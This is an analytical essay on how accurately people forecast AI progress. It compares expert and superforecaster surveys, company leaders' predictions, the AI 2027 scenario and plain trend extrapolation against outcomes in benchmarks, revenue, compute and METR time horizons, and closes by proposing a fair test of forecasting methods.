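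The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The organisers had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low.

Respondents who expected the all-capable machines to arrive after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could be due to chance.

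Cotra came third out of the 421. She had answered a week before o3, and she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, 3.8 times the figure she was given. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.8 would have given $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

Her forecasts for 2026 have been too low on benchmarks as well. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to be 169 at the end of the year, and it passed that in November with 174. She also named ten tasks that AI might manage by December, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about 20% each, so about five should come true if she was well calibrated. When she checked them in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), AIs had finished two Pokémon games and got full marks at the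 mathematical olympiad, and they could probably make a simple visual novel. They had also proved theorems good enough for a top journal, although perhaps they couldn't yet write the papers unaided. That makes roughly four of the ten, with more than four months left in the year.

AI was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra wasn't sure it could manage a child's birthday party. She estimated that overall progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

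### Mathematics and the LEAP panel

The largest comparison of groups is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. It puts the same questions to each group, which in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) meant 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, used the panel's answers and other forecasts to review the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that only company leaders had expected progress sooner than it came.

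Todd, who sits on the panel, also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, which was more bullish than most. AI reached 40% in December 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which overall predicted faster progress than has occurred, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

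Experts also underestimated progress on programming contest problems. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% at the end of 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but between them they had solved three different problems. The jump from one to five therefore exaggerates how much AI had improved, but the median forecast for reaching 33% was still five years too late.

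The miss in mathematics was much larger than any of these. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd also reports an apparent solution to another of the seven in September 2026.

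Other forecasts were only slightly better. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making real discoveries.

Forecasters may even have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on that benchmark. The median answers ranged from 2028 to 2033, depending on the group. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimated that the two were already about level. The comparison is shaky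 because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but it cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have comfortably beaten AI in every quarterly contest.

### Company leaders

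The heads of AI companies have made much bolder predictions than the panels. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence before the end of Donald Trump's presidency. It is too early to judge either forecast.

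Several shorter-term forecasts have failed. In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that this had not come true in any meaningful sense by that September. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. A year later he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Of the five forecasts it has settled, only the one about the gold medal at the olympiad came true.

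Taylor graded twelve public predictions about 2025, from company leaders and others. She judged nine too fast, one too slow, one correct and one partly correct. She warns that people who publish striking predictions about next year tend to be those who expect striking things. One of the nine came from an AI enthusiast who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong, but AI solved one less than a year after his deadline, so he was much closer than the thousand researchers.

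Todd suggests multiplying company leaders' timelines by one to three, because when they forecast six months, the actual time was usually six to eighteen months. By the same rule, a forecast of two years would mean two to six years. But nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, and even over short ones its accuracy depends on which remarks count as forecasts. Leaders should be better informed than outsiders because they see unreleased models, but they also have a reason to impress investors.

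### Jobs, politics and public opinion

Predictions that AI would replace people have been among the least accurate. AI Forecast Ledger lists a prediction by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Taylor quotes a commentator who predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after another six months of improvement.

Those forecasts came from individuals, and the panels were more cautious. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that they were right. Forecasts of AI use, however, were again too low. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

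Some trend forecasters may have overestimated how much AI can do in a real job. Naam found that the original *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal figures, a much wider gap than for time horizons estimated from recent benchmark scores.

Politics and business deals are harder still to predict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of them since 2018, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. In an analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, with half marks for those partly right, it scored 75% on AI companies' products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Many of the misses were too early. For example, the 2018 report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States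 and China within a year, but this took until about 2022.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same split in Kokotajlo's record. The best AI forecasters earned their reputation by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, but Nardo concludes that the course of AI now depends more on things that such trends don't show, such as how voters will respond to an AI disaster or whom a president will listen to.

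### Why so many forecasts were too low

A popular explanation for underestimates is that people expect linear growth and can't picture exponential growth. Todd admits to a version of this mistake, saying he hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score going from 2% to 4% could be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He also says he was wrong to expect a return to older, slower trends. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new rates. Cotra likewise moved her time-horizon forecast for 2026 only slightly above the long-run trend.

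Two LEAP questions make it possible to look for both mistakes. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
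| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. That is almost exactly METR's old trend, which by then had been too slow for two years. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The answers about eight hours look more like forecasts of linear growth. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. If it instead grew by the same number of hours each month, the superforecasters' first answer would lead to eight hours in July 2028, which fits their second answer. The experts' second answer is later than even linear growth would give. This evidence is only suggestive, because a group's two medians needn't come from the same people, and some forecasters may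 have had good reasons to expect progress to slow. But many forecasters seem to have used an old growth rate for this year and roughly linear growth for the years after.

Evidence from the 2022 tournament also points to forecasters assuming low growth rates. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. Over five years, spending would less than double at 11% a year but more than quadruple at 34%, so a forecaster who assumed the lower rate would have been badly wrong even with correct arithmetic.

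The Metaculus forecasters overestimated growth in computing power, a standard example of exponential growth. Poor intuition about exponentials therefore can't fully explain forecasting errors, because it should have led them to underestimate that growth.

Superforecasters probably underestimated AI progress partly because caution works well on other questions. On the tournament's 38 settled questions, predicting no change was more accurate than the individual participants' forecasts, and so was extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. People who have learned from hundreds of such questions to expect little change will do badly when a score goes from 7% to 50% in a year. But this can't explain why the public underestimated progress just as much, or why AI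 researchers gave 2054 as the date for solving a famous mathematical problem.

Superforecasters have since adjusted their forecasts more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose by 0.39 points in nine months, compared with 0.20 for experts. In the table above, they expect faster progress than experts, whereas in 2022 they expected slower progress.

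Some of the apparent bias comes from the choice of questions. Cotra chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and admits that this also makes them easier for AI. The same is true of benchmarks, so a record made up mostly of benchmarks will make forecasters look more prone to underestimate AI progress than a fair sample of human work would. Lists of failed predictions make forecasters look more prone to overestimate it.

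The date of scoring also matters, because the highest score on a benchmark can only go up. When someone checks a December forecast in August or October, as Cotra and Todd did, it may already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. Even an unbiased forecaster's early misses would therefore all be underestimates. This makes Todd's tally somewhat one-sided, and a few of the forecasts he left open may still turn out too high, including his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026.

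Neither kind of selection explains much of the error in the mathematics forecast. The researchers answered in December 2024, before anyone knew the outcome, and 2054 was a poor forecast for something that happened in 2026, whichever scoring date is used.

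## Scenarios and trends compared on the same targets

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, gave numerical forecasts for several quantities that could also have been forecast then by extrapolating trends. Comparing both forecasts with the outcome is fairer than comparing two records on different subjects, but it is possible for only a few targets, and the trend forecasts have to be reconstructed afterwards.

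### Four matched forecasts

| Target | *AI 2027* | Plain trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 120 hours | Slow: 2.2 hours; fast: 11 hours | About 13 hours (estimate) |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 82% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | $39 billion | About $65 billion |
| Largest training run, end of 2025 (operations) | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | About $2 \times 10^{26}$ (guess) |

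The time-horizon trends start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The slow trend uses the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had just reported. The fast trend uses four months, the middle of the range METR gave for 2024. The AI Futures Project took the scenario's figure, three working weeks, from a typical run of its April 2025 model at the scenario's pace.

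The actual 80% horizon at the end of the year has to be estimated. METR's November result was about 40 hours at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon was about a quarter of that, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 10 hours in November and would reach 13 by the end of the year at the latest pace. METR's 80% result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which Todd dates to April, would grow to about 16 hours by the end of the year at the same pace. Compared with 13 hours, the fast trend is too low by a factor of 1.2, the slow trend is too low by a factor of 6, and the scenario is too high by a factor of 9.

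The fast trend's advantage over the scenario depends on that estimate. The scenario would be the closer forecast if the 80% horizon ended the year above 37 hours. Naam uses a reconstruction from benchmark scores that already put the horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which would grow to nearly 60 hours by the end of December. But Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in late October he thought this was on track. Todd's lower figures fit METR's own measurements better.

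The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% at the end of November 2024 to about 72% in early April 2025. Another three months at the same rate gives 85%, exactly the scenario's figure. But a straight line through the percentages would have passed 100% that October, which is impossible, so it is safer to extend the trend in the odds of success. That gives the 82% in the table. The scenario missed by 10.5 points and the odds trend by 7.5.

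OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to about $6 billion at the end of 2024, according to figures it released later. Outsiders' estimates in early 2025 were a little lower. Continued tripling would give $18 billion at the end of 2025, $39 billion in September 2026 and $54 billion at the end of 2026. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion, $38 billion and $55 billion for the leading company on the same dates. Both forecasts were slightly low for 2025 and too low by a factor of 1.7 for September 2026, by which time Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in 2024, to $1 billion, and continuing that growth would give about $50 billion in September 2026, but few people in April 2025 would have used the smaller company's growth to forecast the leader's revenue.

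The trend in training computation comes from two models on the scenario's own chart. Kokotajlo and colleagues put GPT-3, from 2020, at $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and GPT-4, from 2023, at $2 \times 10^{25}$, or growth of about 4.4-fold a year. They gave Agent-1, the model OpenBrain finishes in late 2025, more than three times the computation that this growth implies. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that nobody had yet trained a model on substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, though it had "extremely wide uncertainty". If that is right and GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, as is commonly guessed, the scenario was too high by a factor of 20 and the trend by a factor of 6.

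Trend extrapolation was closer than the scenario on three targets, if the forecaster chose the fast trend for time horizons, and the two methods tied on revenue. Even averaging the growth rates of the slow and fast trends would have given a forecast horizon of 5 hours, which missed by less than the scenario did.

A year earlier, the scenario and the fast trend were much closer in accuracy on time horizons. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the slow trend gives 2.4 hours by that date and the fast trend gives 4.8. Actual progress on the 80% horizon was 1.04 times the pace predicted by the scenario's model. The scenario and the fast trend diverged only in 2026, when the scenario's curve turned sharply upwards while the measured horizon roughly followed the fast trend, doubling every four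 months.

### How much four targets can prove

Four results are very few, and they aren't independent. A company with more revenue can buy more computing power, and a model that is better at METR's tasks will usually be better at SWE-bench too. If the results of $n$ comparisons have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, four comparisons are worth 1.6. Two equally good methods would then produce a clean sweep for a particular one of them about a third of the time.

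Hindsight also favours the trends, because nobody had to commit to a four-month doubling time in April 2025. Doubling times of three or five months would have been just as defensible, and they give 40 hours and 5 hours respectively for the end of 2026. In a March 2025 article, Todd did write down what a continuation of trend would imply for that date. He later judged that about three of his figures were on track and three or four were too slow. That record is worse than the fast trend's, but it may better show how well trend forecasters do when they don't know the answer.

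The comparison is also unfair to the scenario because its authors wrote it at the pace they thought most likely, which was faster than their median. If events moved at 0.7 times the scenario's speed, roughly what Kokotajlo's median implied, the scenario's figure for June 2026 would be the forecast for December. The curve is so steep that six months makes a difference of several doublings. The table scores the scenario as published, and its authors' beliefs would have scored better.

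The two methods weren't really separate, since *AI 2027*'s revenue and SWE-bench figures are almost identical to straight-line extrapolations. The table therefore tests what the scenario added only where it departed from the trend, which it did for training computation and for the time horizon in 2026. In both cases *AI 2027* predicted faster growth than the trend, and its figure was too high.

### Events that have no trend line

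Many of the scenario's claims can't go in the table because there was no trend to extrapolate. Nardo argues that scenario writers do worst on these claims. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government centralises the country's AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was also weakest on politics.

One exception, at least, is the 2021 scenario's prediction of "sweeping AI chip export controls", which Kokotajlo and colleagues count among its successes. The scenario's date was two years late, but a trend forecaster had no way to predict the controls.

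Nardo also says that forecasts are becoming less precise. The 2021 scenario described one world five years ahead, while the *AI 2027* team now gives broad ranges of dates and separate forecasts for whether AI companies coordinate on slowing down. Nardo expected the opposite, because a whole team spent months on the later work and the earlier was a "scrappy post" from a weekend workshop. This overstates the contrast, since Kokotajlo remembers spending two months on the post, working half-time. The broad ranges also have a less worrying explanation. The team publishes probabilities alongside its story, whereas the 2021 post gave only a story, and a single story always looks precise. But Nardo is right that the project's models treat the political response as an external input, so their ranges leave out one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

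A trend forecast that makes no political predictions can't outperform a scenario on politics. The right comparison for a scenario's political claims is a forecast that little will change, which was correct about China's laboratories but would have been wrong about the chip controls. Counting correct predictions isn't enough to compare the two, because a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right most of the time but miss nearly every event that matters. A scenario writer who gave the centralisation of China's laboratories a 30% chance would have done little wrong, but scenarios don't give a probability for each event.

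Trends also don't show the order of events or what causes them. The trends in revenue, computation and time horizons could all have continued whether AI companies used their models for research or only sold them. *AI 2027* claimed that OpenBrain would use its models for AI research, starting with coding, and that research would speed up as a result. The AI Futures Project estimates that in the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In April 2025, there was no series of measurements from which to extrapolate that number.

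This may turn out to be the scenario's best forecast. The 1.7-fold speed-up inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic covers all progress, so software research alone must have sped up by more, and the scenario's figure of 1.9 was about right or somewhat low. But the evidence comes from one company, and at the end of 2025 this forecast looked like the scenario's worst. Still, a plain trend gave no estimate of the speed-up, only the assumption that whatever had driven past growth would continue to do so.

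### Naam's objection

Naam thinks both methods have been forecasting the wrong quantity. When he matches the models, his benchmark estimates of 80% time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for real research and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*'s estimates are 111 and 114 times those figures. When he instead uses the best model on 1 September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

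The OpenAI data are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which appeared three days before Naam's essay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Fitting METR's kind of success curve through the middle of each band gives a rough check on Naam's 12 minutes:

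| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16-minute estimate of the 80% horizon is rough because it comes from a curve through only two points and lies far below the shorter band. But it is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the gap he reports does follow from OpenAI's own numbers. The gap is smaller at 50% reliability, where METR's 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

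Naam's other claim, that real-world horizons are growing dramatically more slowly than the forecasts, looks weaker. He looked only at the 80% reliability horizon, which hardly moves in the table. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not far behind METR's recent pace. The two horizons grow at different rates because agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length and pulls the 80% point down. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. If researchers give agents harder work as they improve, success rates will understate the improvement.

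Google's internal figure comes from material on its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. This supports Naam on the larger question of whether long benchmark horizons have transformed research at Google, but it doesn't settle how long the horizon is.

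Naam lists three replies from critics, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. This objection weakens the case for the 133-fold ratio, because the estimate of 26.7 hours in September is well above what METR's measurements imply. The matched comparison gives 6 or 7 hours, which fits those measurements, so the 33-fold ratio is more believable.

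Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for that.

The third concerns impossible tasks, and it could account for a lot. METR mostly uses tasks that people have completed, but researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve of ordinary steepness ($\beta = 1$), that makes its 80% horizon a quarter as long. If 20% are impossible, the agent has to succeed on every other request, and its 80% horizon falls to zero. Even in OpenAI's best category in the EconoTimes report, monitoring training runs for problems, agents succeeded 79% of the time, and they succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. An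 80% horizon for such a mixture depends heavily on what people ask for.

Success also means different things in the two kinds of measurement. OpenAI's figures are for work without any human intervention. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours. An agent that needed one correction in a day's work therefore failed by the stricter no-intervention standard, although its user may have saved most of the day. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

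METR also measures human time using people who are new to a project, and says on its time-horizon page that this probably overstates how long an expert would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the codebase, OpenAI would count the same job as a shorter task.

None of this removes the gap, and METR has never claimed that its tasks closely resemble real work. In a January note, METR (2026) explains that the problem is hard to fix because anything a computer can grade can also become training material. A computer-graded test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities would therefore have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests in November and wasn't surprised that models did badly on the open-ended ones.

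Naam's objection doesn't change the scores in the matched table, because both methods forecast a benchmark and the outcome column reports that benchmark. It does matter for the date of transformative AI. Compared with an internal 80% horizon of 15 minutes, all of the forecasts are far too high, and the slow trend is the least wrong. But that would be an accident, because real-work horizons in April 2025 must also have been shorter than METR's 15 minutes. A trend fitted to them would have started lower, but nobody had the data to fit one.

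### Energy costs and older technology forecasts

Other fields have compared forecasting methods on far more cases than AI can offer. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from simple statistical models, against actual costs in 2019. The models used only data from before the forecast date. Some extended past costs over time, and others related costs to the amount of the technology installed.

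The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies, probably because government policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

The finding about ranges probably carries over to AI, because experts in many fields are overconfident and a single scenario gives no range. The finding about medians carries over less well. The experts were estimating a cost and weren't asked to work through events year by year, and the models had long records of prices in money, a much better unit than a benchmark score. The underestimate shared by experts and models is also a reason not to treat a trend as a neutral starting point. When a whole industry changes, forecasts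 based on old data go wrong, whether they come from models or experts, as forecasts from the slow time-horizon trend did in 2025.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the accuracy of published forecasts about many technologies was related to their method or to eight other attributes. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

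However, forecasts from groups of experts had the largest share of predicted events that happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. *AI 2027*'s technology forecasts show a similar split. Coding agents and faster research arrived roughly as described, but the time horizon forecast was well off. The split fits the scenario's political forecasts badly, but Fye and colleagues studied only technology forecasts, so their results are weak evidence about politics.

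The study's forecasters chose their own methods, and people tend to use numbers for things that already have a steady record, so some of the advantage of quantitative methods may come from easier targets. The contrast between quantitative and qualitative methods is also broader than the one between trends and scenarios, and *AI 2027* uses both kinds of method. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason is unclear from the data, so this is a weak reason for confidence in forecasts about AI.

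### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, someone other than the forecasters would choose the targets. The targets should include benchmarks, revenue, computing power, use at work and government decisions, each with a named source and a date for settling it. The organisers would also need a rule for what happens if a measure changes or becomes unusable. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and again in November, and that alone could shift a result by a factor of two, for or against a forecaster.

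Several people should be randomly assigned to each method, with the same information and the same number of hours. *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year, and the trend forecasts in the table take an afternoon. If the scenario had been more accurate, the extra work might have been the reason. Random assignment would also stop the more optimistic people from all choosing scenarios.

In a cheaper design, each forecaster first extrapolates the trends and gives 10%, 50% and 90% estimates for every target, then writes a scenario and may revise the estimates. Comparing the two sets shows how much the writing changed accuracy, because the person's general skill and optimism affect both. A control group would spend the same time thinking about the targets without writing a scenario, since extra thought might itself improve accuracy. The design would also show whether people's ranges become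 too narrow after months spent on one vivid future, as experiments by Tetlock and by Tversky and Kahneman suggest they might.

The scoring rule should give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. It should also account for the size of each miss, measured in doublings for quantities that grow exponentially. Forecasts of how high a quantity will be on a given date need a separate score from forecasts of when it will reach a given level. For events with no trend line, both scenarios and trend extrapolations should be compared with a baseline that always predicts no change.

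The hardest requirement is getting enough independent results. If one method wins 60% of comparisons, it takes about 190 independent targets to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If it wins 75%, it takes about 30. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, a thousand targets from the same year provide no more information than two independent ones, so even the 75% case would take about fifteen yearly rounds. Quarterly rounds would be quicker, though neighbouring quarters share many of the same surprises. Organisers could also give the task to AI models whose training data end at different past dates and score their forecasts against what happened next. That would supply many more starting points, provided the training data contained no information from after those dates.
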